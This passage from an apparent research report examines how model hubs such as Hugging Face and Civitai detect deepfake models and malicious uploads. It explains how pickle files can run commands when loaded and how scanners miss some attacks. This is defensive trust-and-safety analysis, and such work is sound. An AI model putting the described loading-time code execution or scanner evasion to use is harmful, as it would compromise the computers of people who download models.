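Hubs can act quickly on outside evidence that they can verify. Hugging Face acted the same day on the malware that JFrog found in November. A security company can point to the malicious code in a file, and a reviewer can check it. A victim who says she never agreed to be in a model has no equivalent proof to attach, even though she knows better than anyone whether she agreed.

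### Why harmful models go unreported

An abusive post on a social network often reaches people who dislike it, some of whom complain, whereas a tailored model mostly reaches people who went looking for it. *Deepfakes on Demand* counted almost 35,000 downloadable deepfake models, which had been downloaded nearly 15 million times since late 2022, or roughly 430 times each on average. Most of the people who downloaded them presumably wanted them and would lose access to them by reporting them. A popular abusive model therefore doesn't necessarily attract more complaints than an obscure one.

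The people with the strongest reason to report a model seldom know it exists. The person a model depicts doesn't get a notification when someone uploads it. If she later finds a fake picture of herself, she usually can't tell from the picture which model produced it. The person who made the picture may not have got the model through a hub's website, since Wang and colleagues found two commercial services that offered 3,930 tailored models ready to run. In that case, she would have to trace the picture through the service to the hub, and then find the right file there.

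Public figures get some help from researchers and journalists who search for deepfakes of them. In *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, Shultz (2026) audited 5,872 members of national parliaments in the EU and found 138 women and nine men linked to deepfake pornography. That audit looked for pictures and web pages, which are easier to find by name than models are. Most targets have nobody searching on their behalf. In Bouchaud and Semenzin's experiment, recognisable people made up only 3.6% of the requests to the image-editing Spaces. Any other real people in those requests would have had no way of knowing that a stranger had uploaded their photograph.

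Shultz and colleagues argue in *Targeted and Ignored* that regulators should take this burden off victims by acting on their own initiative, and should judge success by how much abuse they prevent, not how much material they take down. They are right about the burden, but prevention is harder to measure than takedowns because there is no record of images that were never made.

Some people who find a model will hesitate to report it publicly. The page for one complaint on Hugging Face, *Ethical issue(s)*, displays the account name of the person who opened it. A victim can use a pseudonym, but writing "this is me" under a deepfake model still confirms her identity to the uploader and to everyone who follows the repository. It may also alert people who hadn't noticed the model. She can avoid this by reporting to the email address, if she knows about it. Public threads are useful in other cases,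 such as when several users pool evidence about a suspicious file. A hub might therefore reasonably keep them for technical faults and make reports about people private by default.

Other uploads have few visitors who could report them. The people who get access to a gated repository are mostly those who wanted its contents enough to ask, and a private repository has no outside visitors. Bouchaud and Semenzin excluded private and gated Spaces from their audit, so even researchers looking for abuse didn't see inside them. Two of the measures on Hugging Face's 2023 list are asking an owner to gate a model and asking the owner to make it private. Both reduce the number of people who can download the model, but also the number who could report that it is still causing harm.

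Visitors to a public repository can also find almost no information about what it holds. Wang and colleagues examined 942 Hugging Face repositories that store files of tailored image models, including some models that Civitai had already banned. They found that 62% had no model card and another 18.47% had an empty one. About a third of the repositories held more than 100 model files each. A visitor to one of these would see a long list of file names and would have to download and run a file to be sure what it did. Many users don't need to open the page, because an outside archive links directly to the files.

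Only 11.68% of the repositories carried Hugging Face's "Not For All Audiences" label, which puts a warning in front of violent or sexual content. Some of the others may not have needed it, since about a quarter of the tailored models across all the hubs were not sexual. But labels are also scarce partly because many repositories lack model cards. In 2023, Hugging Face described the label as a tag in the model card, which other users could add only by proposing an edit for the owner to accept. Owners who never wrote a card are unlikely to be watching for proposed edits.

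Reports can also produce uneven results. The title of 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* describes one example. If complaints drive removals, what gets removed depends partly on who complains, and governments have more staff to file complaints than private individuals do.

### The Transformer episode

In July 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that Hugging Face was hosting thousands of AI models of real people, many of them apparently meant for sexual images. More than a week later the models were still up. The publication Transformer then searched the site and found dozens of models explicitly designed to make pornographic images of female celebrities. It wrote that finding this material "was not difficult". One of the models, for sexual images of an actress whose likeness looked teenage, had been on the site for almost five months.

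Shortly before publishing, Transformer sent Hugging Face the addresses of all the models it had reviewed. Brigitte Tousignant, the company's head of communications, replied that its team was "always working on identifying content that goes against our guidelines", including content that people report. Tousignant asked anyone who knew of such content to report it on the site or by email. Transformer also asked whether the company was looking for these models itself or relying on others to find them, but got no answer.

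By 24 July Hugging Face had removed some but not all of the models on the list. A video model of the same actress remained, although its description referred to a film that came out when she was 15. The accounts that had uploaded most of the material were still active, and a brief further search found many more deepfake models from the same people. Transformer said it would send those addresses too.

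Hugging Face has a reasonable case for asking for specifics, because a reviewer can't tell from a news story about thousands of models which files to open, and some likeness models may be within the rules. There is also some evidence that the company looks for abuse itself. In April 2025, the page for its safety team, *Trust and Safety*, listed a recently updated dataset for an "abuse scanner bot", without explaining what the bot scanned for. More recently, according to the Joint Economic Committee's summary of WIRED's reporting, the company acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers of image-editing tools adopt and said it was working on the problem. It also maintained that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform would not be technically possible. That is true of models that people download and run at home, but more debatable for Spaces, which run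 on Hugging Face's own computers, although each one can have different code.

None of this explains why Hugging Face left the prolific uploaders' other models in place. Once a reviewer has confirmed that an account posted several models for making deepfake pornography, the obvious next step is to check the rest of the account, which doesn't require another report. Hugging Face seems to have treated each address on the journalists' list as a separate complaint and acted only on those.

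### What a delay costs

Removing a model from a hub stops new downloads but doesn't affect the copies people already have. Suppose people download a model 50 times a day and the hub removes it after 14 days. The hub cannot recall the 50 × 14 = 700 copies already downloaded. This figure is realistic, since the tailored models that Wang and colleagues found on Hugging Face averaged 699 downloads each.

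The 14 days consist of the time until someone reports the model and the time the hub takes to act. If the first report arrives on day 12 and staff need two days to review it, faster reporting would help far more than faster review:

| Case | Days until report | Days for review | Copies left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 | 2 | 700 |
| Review takes half as long | 12 | 1 | 650 |
| Report comes in half the time | 6 | 2 | 400 |
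| Both | 6 | 1 | 350 |

The result reverses if a user reports the model on day 2 and the report then waits 12 days for a reviewer. Halving the review time would then leave 400 copies, compared with 650 if the reporting time were halved. A hub needs to know which delay is longer before it decides whether to hire more reviewers or make models easier to report. Hugging Face doesn't publish its response times, so outsiders can't tell which delay is longer there.

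Both delays may be far longer than this. At 50 downloads a day, a model that stayed up for 150 days, about as long as the one Transformer found, would leave 7,500 downloaded copies. The calculation also assumes a steady download rate. If 400 of the 700 downloads came in the first three days, when the model was new and prominent, removing it on day 8 would prevent fewer than 300.

A hub could nearly eliminate the delay between receiving a report and acting on it by hiding every reported model until someone had reviewed it. But anyone could then take a competitor's model offline with a false complaint. As a compromise, the hub could hide a model immediately only for the most serious allegations, or when the reporter has been reliable before.

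Even one downloaded copy of a model may be enough to do serious harm, and whoever has it can upload it again elsewhere. Shultz argues that takedown rules cannot reach abuse that people produce with tools on their own computers. That is true of copies already downloaded, but how many people have a copy still depends on how long the hub leaves the model up.

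## Scanning files for malicious code

Scanning for malicious code is the most automated part of vetting and the least dependent on user reports. A model has no legitimate reason to read someone's saved passwords or give a stranger control of their computer, so a hub doesn't have to ask about consent or weigh the uploader's purpose. The harmful instructions are also in the file itself, where a program can often find them in seconds.

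### Why loading a model can run a program

A running model exists in the computer's memory as a structure of connected objects, such as layers, settings and large arrays of numbers. Saving the model writes a file from which other software can rebuild that structure. Python, the programming language most AI developers use, has a built-in format for this called pickle. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes it as the default format for weights in PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library.

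A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python carries out in order. Storing a sentence takes only a few instructions, which amount to "here is some text" and "stop". To rebuild something more complex, the file can tell Python to import a function, which is a named piece of code already on the user's computer, and then call it with inputs that the file supplies. An ordinary model uses these steps to turn stored numbers back into an array, for example. A malicious file can import the function that runs system commands and call it with a command to download a virus.

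The command runs as soon as the user loads the model, before anyone gives it a prompt. The remaining instructions can still rebuild a working model, so the user may notice nothing wrong.

Hugging Face developed another format, safetensors, to avoid this problem. A safetensors file starts with a table of the name, shape and position of each array, and the rest is numbers. The format has no instruction for importing or calling a function, so loading the file doesn't run any code from it.

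Many repositories offer both safetensors and pickle files. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) found that 95.7% of safetensors adoptions came from Hugging Face's automatic conversion tool, and that 98.7% of repositories that used the tool kept their old PyTorch files. Anyone who loads the old file gets no benefit from the new one. Some new models also still use pickle. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular repositories created in the year to June 2026 and found pickle files in 929 of them (9.3%), including models from OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM.

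Some models need program code that safetensors can't hold. If researchers invent a new kind of layer, standard software can't use its weights, so the researchers add their own Python files to the repository. Siddiq and colleagues found such custom code in 36,697 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74% of the total, and in 4.65% of those on ModelScope. The code runs only if the user turns on an option called "trust_remote_code", and it can then do anything on the computer that the user could do. Siddiq and colleagues also read hundreds of developers' discussions of the option and found that many people thought it only gave permission to load a model's metadata.

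### What Hugging Face checks

Hugging Face runs three kinds of scan itself and shows results from outside security companies. In July 2026, its documentation listed two of these companies, Protect AI and JFrog. The documentation didn't list VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, although VirusTotal (2025) had announced the previous October that its results appeared on Hugging Face's file pages.

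| Scan | What it looks for | What appears |
|---|---|---|
| ClamAV antivirus | Known malware in any file | A badge on the file, and a warning on the repository if a file fails |
| Pickle import scan | Functions that a pickle file would import | A list of the imports, with suspicious ones highlighted |
| TruffleHog | Passwords and access keys left in files | An email to the owner |
| Protect AI's Guardian | Any way for a model file to run code | An alert with a link to a report |
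| JFrog | Code in model files, and whether it does harm | A verdict with an explanation |
| VirusTotal | Malware | A verdict with a link to a public report |

The antivirus scan runs every time someone changes a repository and can take a few minutes, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. ClamAV originally missed attacks that used pickle, so Hugging Face added the import scan. Cisco has since announced that it will scan every public file on the site with an updated version of ClamAV with custom detection features.

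The import scan reads a pickle's instructions without running them. Hugging Face warns that the scan is "not 100% foolproof" and that users are responsible for checking whether a file is safe.

Secret scanning mainly protects the uploader, who may have left a working password in a file by mistake. According to Hugging Face's *Secrets Scanning*, the site emails owners only about secrets it has confirmed to work, and owners can turn the emails off. Many secrets stay online anyway. In Ayrey's *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets*, the company behind TruffleHog reported 221,303 working credentials in 6,003 public datasets. Datasets often consist of text copied from the web, so many of these credentials may belong to people other than the uploader. In those cases, the uploader gets the email but can't cancel the credential.

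A finding from any of these scanners normally leads to a label and doesn't block the file. Hugging Face's page on malware describes a warning to users and advice to the owner to remove the file, but no automatic removal. *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, an article published by DeepLearning.AI, likewise reported that in most cases the site flags a problem and leaves users to download at their own risk. (Protect AI and JFrog sell automatic blocking to their own customers.)

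Staff can still disable a repository. In *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, Cornelißen (2026) found that all five malicious language models Düzgün reported on 27 November had been disabled by 29 November.

Other hubs do much less. *When Secure Isn't* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) compared five hubs and found documented scanning only on Hugging Face. Siddiq and colleagues found none on ModelScope either. Maintainers of OpenMMLab, a collection of computer-vision models, review every contribution by hand, but it had only 16 repositories.

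### Findings and false alarms

In early 2024, JFrog scanned Hugging Face for known attacks and found around 100 suspect models. About 20% of them opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets someone else control the computer remotely. But *Some Models Pose Security Risk* noted that security researchers may have uploaded many of these models as tests.

Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* gave much larger figures a year later. By April 2025 the company had scanned 4.47 million versions of models in 1.41 million repositories and reported 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models. Protect AI flags anything that could run code, whatever the code does, arguing that attackers can make harmful code look innocent. The figures therefore don't show how many models are malicious.

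JFrog's scanner extracts the code from a model and examines what it would do to determine whether to flag the model. When it launched the scanner on Hugging Face in March 2025, JFrog (2025) said that more than 96% of the models then marked "unsafe" because of pickle scanning were false positives. At least 28,000 others were marked "suspicious", including one with 3 million downloads a month, and JFrog warned that users would learn to ignore the label.

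JFrog was promoting a rival product, but independent researchers have found similar problems. Qin and colleagues collected Hugging Face's verdicts on 8,859 pickle files from popular repositories. The site labelled 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers inspected all 21 "unsafe" files and found nothing malicious.

Most of the 21 were models for detecting things in pictures, and they used getattr, a function that looks up part of a Python object by name. These models use it to find their own components, but an attacker could use it to reach a function that runs commands. A scanner that checks only which functions a file imports can't distinguish between these uses.

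Estimates of the false-alarm rate depend heavily on which files researchers test. PickleScan, the tool behind Hugging Face's import scan, wrongly flagged 25% of the harmless files in one of Qin and colleagues' tests. That sample was not typical, because it consisted of the 21 "unsafe" files and 685 others for which Hugging Face had no valid result. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) found that PickleScan wrongly flagged 16 (6%) of the 252 harmless models in a different collection.

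Malware is rare, so most alarms on a real hub are false. Ali and Case ran four existing scanners on 10,000 recent models and pooled the results. The scanners flagged 565 models, of which eight were malicious, a precision of 1.4%. One of the four scanners flags nearly everything, so a hub that chose its scanners carefully would probably do better.

Ali and Case built a tool that avoids many of these alarms by running the model. It loads each model in isolation, gives it a made-up input and monitors the model's requests to the operating system. The tool raises an alarm if a model reads a password file and then sends data to an outside address, but not if it only imports a suspicious function. It flagged none of the 252 harmless models.

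However, it caught only 47 of 84 malicious models, a recall of 56%. Most of the models it missed did nothing harmful when they ran (16 only printed a message), but others were written for Windows or needed software that the test computer lacked. An attack that waits for a particular input or date could also escape this kind of test. Ali and Case recommend using both methods, since a scanner that reads the file can find code that never runs during the test.

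The tool took an average of 17.8 seconds per model, excluding download time, so one copy could check about 4,856 models a day. People add new models to Hugging Face at close to that rate. One copy would need more than 600 days to check the 3 million already there, but a hub could run many copies at once.

Qin and colleagues propose an alternative that reads a pickle file's instructions in order, without running the file, and tracks how it uses each suspicious function. A language model then judges whether that use looks like ordinary loading. On their collection of 1,051 files, the method found all 92 malicious ones and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the rest. At that rate, the 9,544 pickle files in the popular repositories they studied would produce about 67 false alarms, few enough for a small team to review by hand.

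These results also help explain why estimates of how much malware Hugging Face hosts differ so widely. Düzgün's five malicious models were about 1.5 per million repositories, whereas Ali and Case found 41 in 105,000 recent uploads, or about 390 per million. Düzgün's report concerned one format, GGUF, used to run language models on people's own computers, while Ali and Case's tool covered 36 formats. Ali and Case described only two of the 41 as real-world malware, which suggests that many of the others were tests or demonstrations. One of the two opened a reverse shell. People had downloaded it 108 times in three days, and none of Hugging Face's scanners had detected it.

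### What scanners miss

Choosing a safer file format doesn't remove the need for scanning. Digregorio and colleagues examined two tools meant to make loading models safer: the "safe mode" of Keras, a library for building neural networks, and Skops, which Hugging Face introduced for sharing simpler models. Both describe models in a text format that is supposed to hold data, not code. The researchers found six previously unknown vulnerabilities, three in each tool, that let a malicious model run any code while loading. Google's security team, which handled some of the Keras reports, told the researchers that "models are code". The developers have since fixed all six vulnerabilities.

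Several weeks after the vulnerabilities became public, Digregorio and colleagues got permission to upload a working attack for each one to Hugging Face. The site labelled three of the six "unsafe". A fourth never got a final verdict because one scan stayed in the queue. The site labelled the other two "safe", although none of the scanners supported their format. It also labelled two harmless Keras models "unsafe" because they contained custom code, even though that code did nothing. Hugging Face shows the most severe verdict from any of its scanners, so adding a scanner can catch more attacks but also adds that scanner's false alarms.

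The "safe" label can make people less careful. In a small survey by the same researchers, 39 of 53 people who had loaded or shared models said they would feel more comfortable loading one from a hub with security scanning. That reaction is understandable, since few users would guess that "safe" might mean no scanner could read the file.

Scanners are also weak at checking custom code. Siddiq and colleagues ran ClamAV, PickleScan and two similar tools on repositories with custom code, and the tools reported nothing in the parts that run when a model loads. Because these tools mostly examine model files, this result is weak evidence that the accompanying Python files are safe. A broader search for malware patterns flagged 7% of the Hugging Face repositories, but more than four-fifths of the matches were to the signature of a 3D graphics format. None of the five hubs in the study isolates custom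 code when a model loads.

The fake language model that JFrog found in November ran its password stealer through custom code, according to ThreatRoundup. Five hours later, the same account uploaded another malicious model that contained no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning. A simple check for weights might have caught it.

Attackers can also design files to get past scanners. Ali and Case tested four existing scanners against 29 published examples, and none caught all of them. Developers can update a scanner once a method becomes known, but until then files that use it may look clean.

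Even a perfect malware scanner would not show what a model produces. An adapter that makes nude pictures of a real woman can be a safetensors file containing only numbers, with no code to detect. Abliterated models and models with backdoors in their weights can pass for the same reason. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* lists nine types of model file that the company's scanner reads, and safetensors is not one of them. Hugging Face's "safe" label therefore refers to the user's computer, and "no malicious code found" would be more accurate.

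## Screening names, descriptions and accounts

Even when an adapter contains no malicious code, the uploader may explain on its page what it is for. A hub can search such pages with little computation because it already stores the text and doesn't have to load the weights or generate images, though uploaders write most of that text.

### What a hub can read without opening the weights

A model's page has a title, usually some tags, and often a description and sample images. The uploader may also declare the base model, training data and trigger words. The hub can check which account posted the model, what else that account has posted, and which outside websites the description links to.

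A program can easily read much of this. According to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), Hugging Face offers a structured record of every model, with its author, creation date, task, tags, downloads and likes. Civitai's developer documentation shows a similar record with yes-or-no flags for adult content, real people and minors. Some of these fields are only as accurate as what the uploader entered. Hugging Face sorts models into categories using the header of the model card, according to its *LLM Course documentation*, so a moderator who browses by category depends on uploaders to label their own models.

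Many uploaders leave the fields for base model and training dataset blank. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) covered 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face and found that 29.6% named a base model and 7.1% named a training dataset. Popular models have better documentation. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found model cards for 498 of the 500 most downloaded models. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) covered 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads and found that 39% listed their datasets.

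Makers of tailored image generators usually name the base model, presumably because users can't run an adapter without it. Wang and colleagues found the name for 92% of their collection. But the name rarely indicates misuse. A third of the collection used one popular family of illustration models, which people also use for harmless work.

A base model can still affect what share of its derivatives are adult. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared derivatives of three generations of Stable Diffusion on Civitai. The first generation had 37,075 adult derivatives, and SDXL, a later one, had 19,015. The second generation, whose developer had filtered adult images out of the training data, had only 186. It was also less popular overall, so the raw counts exaggerate the difference. The ratio of adult derivatives to others was 0.20 for the second generation, 0.49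 for the first and 0.69 for SDXL.

For language models, the declared base model and data can be much stronger evidence. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) describes a model whose card didn't mention whether it would refuse harmful requests. The researchers could still classify it because the card listed a base model without safeguards and a toxic fine-tuning dataset. They found other such models by starting from a few known ones and following their connections to others, which only works if uploaders declare those connections.

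Trigger words don't always indicate a model's content. Wang and colleagues used software to compare the meaning of 202,617 disclosed triggers with the models' descriptions and with the harmful services the models offered. About 27% of the triggers bore little resemblance to either. One uploader used the same personal identifier as a trigger in 74 models. A filter for offensive words would miss this identifier, but its reuse is good evidence that one person made all 74 models.

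### From 99 keywords to 23,947 models

Wang and colleagues' search for tailored image generators shows how a hub might use these signals together. They started from the hubs' policies and picked 99 words, about ten for each of ten categories of forbidden service. They entered the words into the hubs' search engines and kept only full models and LoRA adapters, leaving 42,906 candidates.

Many of the candidates were not image generators. The researchers used GPT-5, an OpenAI model that reads text and images, to rate from 1 to 3 how clearly each candidate could make images from text, based on its title, tags, description and sample images. They kept only the 28,948 with the top rating. GPT-5 then rated the evidence for each of 17 kinds of harmful service on a four-point scale, and the researchers again counted only the top rating. This left the final 23,947 models on eight hubs.

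Two people checked each pass on a random sample of 500 models. In the first pass, every model GPT-5 had accepted was an image generator, but it had missed about 10% of the image generators. The uploaders of the missed models had typically named a family of image models without saying that the adapter made images. In the second pass, the two people agreed on 93.65% of their labels and settled the rest by discussion. Compared with their final labels, GPT-5 had a precision of 88.19% and a recall of 93.72%.

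The people and GPT-5 used matching criteria, so the scores measure how well GPT-5 applied Wang and colleagues' definition of a harmful service. Someone with a narrower definition would count more false alarms.

The recall figure also covers only models that the keyword search found and the first pass accepted. If the first pass was as likely to accept harmful models as others, the two passes together kept about 84% (0.9015 × 0.9372) of the harmful image generators among the candidates. Wang and colleagues call their total a lower bound, which is probably right, although at the measured precision about 2,800 of the models in it are false alarms.

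Some of GPT-5's mistakes would be easy for a person to avoid. One uploader explicitly discouraged using a model for political manipulation, and GPT-5 treated the warning as evidence that the model was for political misinformation. It treated a copyright disclaimer on another page as a sign of infringement. It also missed real people and fictional characters when uploaders used nicknames or unusual spellings that human reviewers recognised.

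Simple keyword matching does worse because it ignores context. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) used a similar method to find language models with their safeguards removed. It searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, some in Chinese and Japanese, and added everything posted by 15 prolific accounts. This produced 17,727 candidates. GPT-5 kept 12,360 and rejected the other 30%.

### The same check on a million uploads

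GPT-5 judged about 83% of Wang and colleagues' pool harmful, a far higher share than a hub would find among all its uploads.

Suppose a hub receives 1,000,000 uploads, of which 1% break its rules. A classifier with a recall of 94% flags 9,400 of the 10,000 violations. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 990,000 harmless uploads, it adds 49,500 false alarms. Its precision is

9,400 ÷ (9,400 + 49,500) ≈ 16%.

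About five out of six flags would be wrong, even though the classifier finds nearly all the violations.

The 5% is an assumption. Wang and colleagues don't give a false-alarm rate for harmless models, but their other figures allow a rough estimate. If the precision and recall from the sample held for the whole pool, GPT-5 wrongly flagged about 2,800 of some 6,400 harmless models, or 44%. The 90% accuracy they report for the sample suggests a lower rate of about 14%. The estimates may differ because a model could have several labels. Both rates are much higher than 5%, but every harmless model in that pool had matched a suspicious keyword. Speech recognisers and translation models should be easier to classify correctly.

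A precision of 16% is far too low for automatic removal, but it may be good enough for choosing which uploads people should review. At 4,000 new models a day, roughly the rate at which Hugging Face grew in the first half of 2026, a million uploads would take 250 days to arrive, and the classifier would flag about 236 a day. If each took two minutes to review, one person could check them all in a working day. With a false-alarm rate of 20%, the hub would need three or four reviewers.

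The hub could reduce the work by running a keyword search first. Suppose the keywords match 80% of the violations and 2% of the harmless models, and the classifier then wrongly flags 20% of the harmless models that matched, since these are harder to judge. Staff would have to review 11,480 models instead of 58,900, and precision would rise to 66%. But the hub would find 7,520 violations instead of 9,400. The 1,880 it no longer found would be models with innocent wording, which users are least likely to recognise and report.

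### Two studies of deepfake models

*Deepfakes on Demand* relied on tags and human judgement. For the main count, the researchers collected all 34,439 models that Civitai's uploaders had tagged as depicting famous people. They then looked for signs that a model was meant for sexual images, such as suggestive tags, account names and descriptions. The tags on 2,975 of the models indicated that the person depicted had appeared in pornography. Two of the most obvious tags for adult content appeared on only 77 and 46 models.

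This method depends on accurate tagging. The count misses uploaders who leave out the tag for famous people and wrongly includes those who apply it to cartoon characters. The researchers also didn't generate images, for ethical reasons, so they couldn't check what the models produced.

In a second part of the study, they labelled 15,349 models by hand. They searched Civitai and Hugging Face for models named after two families of image generator, Stable Diffusion and Flux, and excluded those with few downloads. From each model's name and description they judged whether it was meant to depict a real person, looking up names they didn't know. They found 2,081 deepfake models, but the share varied enormously between the hubs and families. The last column below shows the precision that a classifier with 94% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate would have in each group:

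| Group | Models labelled | Deepfake models | Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, Hugging Face | 3,872 | 11 | 0.28% | 5% |
| Stable Diffusion, Civitai | 7,119 | 799 | 11% | 70% |
| Flux, Hugging Face | 1,286 | 186 | 14.5% | 76% |
| Flux, Civitai | 3,072 | 1,085 | 35% | 91% |

The same classifier would be nearly useless in the first group and very good in the last. A hub could therefore find more violations with the same reviewers by starting with the kinds of model where violations are common. These base rates are from late 2024 and cover only models with a reasonable number of downloads (on Civitai, only LoRA adapters), so they don't describe either hub today.

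Model names were weak evidence of sexual purpose. The researchers classed only 257 of the deepfake models as sexual from their names, mostly because the person depicted worked in pornography. They suspect that some uploaders conceal the intended use to stay within the hubs' rules. Sample images were no more reliable. Civitai's rules at the time mainly covered what the samples showed, so a model intended for sexual images could still have non-sexual samples.

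In May 2026, Kamachee and colleagues ran a much broader search, checking Civitai and Hugging Face for seven terms that people often use as coded references to sexual deepfakes or abuse material. They limited the search to generators of adult content on Civitai and to image and video generators on Hugging Face. They found over 29,000 models, most of them on Civitai.

They warn that a term in a model's name doesn't prove its purpose. Several of the seven terms are ordinary words with many innocent uses, and nobody read the 29,000 pages to check how the terms were used. The figure is best understood as the number of pages a hub's reviewers would have to check if it screened for these terms. Nobody knows how many of the models are abusive, and the search missed any abusive models whose uploaders avoided the terms.

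Some evidence suggests that checking models at upload makes a difference. *Deepfakes on Demand* cites a progress report in which Civitai counted 400 blocked attempts to upload models optimised for making CSAM, and five to ten removals a month. The researchers found no models on either hub designed for photorealistic pictures of minors, but a search of names and tags would probably have missed any that uploaders had disguised.

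### What accounts and shared links reveal

Once a hub has confirmed one violation, it has good reason to check the account's other uploads. One Civitai user had uploaded 975 of the deepfake models in that study. In Wang and colleagues' collection, 14 of the 7,372 developers had each made more than 100 models.

But most uploaders have almost no history to examine. Half of the 2,804 people who had posted deepfake models on Civitai had posted only one. 10a Labs found that 61% of the accounts producing language models without safeguards had published only one.

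An account can post many suspicious models without specialising in them. 10a Labs calculated what share of each major redistributor's output had its safeguards removed. For the largest, which posts compressed copies of other people's models, the share was 80%. Another account had posted 364 such models among more than 26,000 conversions of all kinds. A reviewer would have good reason to check everything on the first account, but would find mostly ordinary models on the second.

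People can also spread their models over several accounts or hubs, but they may still direct customers to the same payment page or contact address. Wang and colleagues used these shared destinations to connect the accounts. Descriptions of 5,405 of the tailored models contained 1,393 different outside links. Of these links, 43% led to sites where people pay for content or memberships, and others led to social media, chat groups or shared documents.

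The researchers treated every model, account and outside link as a point in a network. They connected each model to its account, to the links in its description and to any other model it referred users to. If two models from different accounts on different hubs link to the same payment page, both models, both accounts and the page belong to one group, along with anything else connected to any of them.

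This produced 6,879 groups. The researchers excluded groups with only one model and groups whose models were linked only by a shared account. They call the remaining 398 groups campaigns, and these cover 5,090 models, or 21% of the collection. Two security professionals examined 100 of the campaigns and judged 96% genuine.

The largest campaign had 668 models on three hubs, most of them for pornography or copyrighted characters. Two shared documents connected nearly all of them: a form on which customers could choose from 649 priced characters and art styles, and a list of 914 completed commissions. Another campaign used 40 pornographic and deepfake models to advertise a service for mass-producing social media accounts. A moderator who opened any one of these models would have seen a single adapter with a link at the bottom.

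The method is called guilt by association, and it could implicate innocent people. One link that many people use, such as a popular tutorial, could join dozens of strangers into a single group. Wang and colleagues also built the network only from models they had already classed as harmful, so they showed that known harmful models cluster together, but not that following the links would lead to harmful models the classifier had missed. A hub could test this by following links from confirmed violations to unflagged models and having staff review a sample.

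### Blank, disguised and honest descriptions

A text classifier can't screen a description that the uploader left blank, as most uploaders did in the Hugging Face repositories that archive image models. The file name may then be the only indication of what an upload contains, and a name chosen for the uploader's own convenience may mean nothing to anyone else.

Disguised wording is harder to measure. Wang and colleagues read the names of all the models in their collection and found 66 (0.3%) in which the uploader had disguised a sensitive word. However, they had found these models through a keyword search, which would have missed any model whose uploader had successfully disguised the sensitive words everywhere on its page.

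A description can also suggest content that a model doesn't have. Four developers filled the descriptions of 12 models with 107 politically sensitive Chinese phrases that had nothing to do with the models. They explained on the pages that this was protection against theft, because the phrases might get a copied page removed from a hub with strict political censorship. A screening program that relied on the descriptions would flag an adapter for drawing people as political content.

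Screening descriptions for keywords may hurt honest uploaders most. The model descriptions studied in *Deepfakes on Demand* mentioned pornography 765 times, in some cases to ask people not to make any. A keyword filter would flag those pages but pass an identical model with no description. If a hub removed the flagged models, uploaders would soon learn to write less, and the pages would become less useful to everyone, including people checking whether a model depicts them.

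*Deepfakes on Demand* suggests requiring anyone who uploads a model of a real person to state whether that person consented, and to provide evidence. None of the model cards the researchers examined mentioned consent. Uploaders would gain nothing by leaving the answer blank, because the hub could refuse the model for that reason. But the hub would still have to notice that a model with a blank page depicts a real person.

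## Finding copies and derivatives of a known model

A hub can recognise a model with a blank page if someone has already identified the same model elsewhere. To do so, it must be able to tell that the upload is a copy of the known model or was derived from it. The easiest method works only for exact copies.

### Exact copies

A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a code of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and the chance that two different files share one is negligible. Civitai identifies all its models this way, according to 404 Media. A hub can keep the hash of every model it removes and check each new upload against the list, even if the uploader has renamed the file.

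Any change to a model file completely changes its hash, including converting it from pickle to safetensors or editing a note in its header. Compressing the weights to lower precision, which people often do to fit a large language model on a laptop, also changes the hash, even though the compressed copy gives nearly the same answers as the original.

This sensitivity helps check that two people have exactly the same file. For example, *Audit Before You Merge* (2026), a study of combining adapters, lists part of each adapter's hash so readers can confirm they are using the same version.

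### What uploaders declare

Reading the base-model field on a model's page takes as little effort as comparing hashes, and it can reveal derivatives that a hash would miss. But the field is optional and blank for most models, and Hugging Face doesn't verify it.

Makers of tailored image generators disclose the base model much more often, doing so for 92.43% of the models that Wang and colleagues collected. Three families accounted for 79% of these: Illustrious (7,917 models), early versions of Stable Diffusion (4,812), and Pony (4,779).

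Some declarations of a model's parent are wrong. *Audit Before You Merge* excluded two adapters from a public hub, one because it had no effect and the other because it belonged to a different base model. Other uploaders claim work that isn't theirs. In June 2024, Llama3-V turned out to be largely a copy of another team's model. Anyone who uploads a derivative of a banned model also has a reason not to name its parent.

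### Comparing weights

Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so a derivative still resembles its parent. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that measures this resemblance without downloading the whole model.

The tool reads the file's header to find where each table of weights is stored, then reads 32 blocks of 16,384 consecutive numbers from each of the main tables. The positions of the blocks depend on the table's role, layer and size but not on its contents, so the tool samples two models of the same shape in the same places. For a language model with 7 billion weights, the tool takes about two minutes and reads 100–300 MB instead of about 15 GB.

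Next, the tool calculates the cosine similarity of the samples. If x₁, x₂ and so on are weights from one model and y₁, y₂ and so on are the corresponding weights from another, then

cosine = (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + …) ÷ (√(x₁² + x₂² + …) × √(y₁² + y₂² + …)).

The cosine similarity between two samples of weights is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose three weights in a base model are 3, −1 and 2. The same weights in a fine-tuned version might be 3.1, −0.9 and 2, which gives a cosine of 0.999. In an independently trained model, they might be −1, 2 and 2.5, which gives a cosine of 0.

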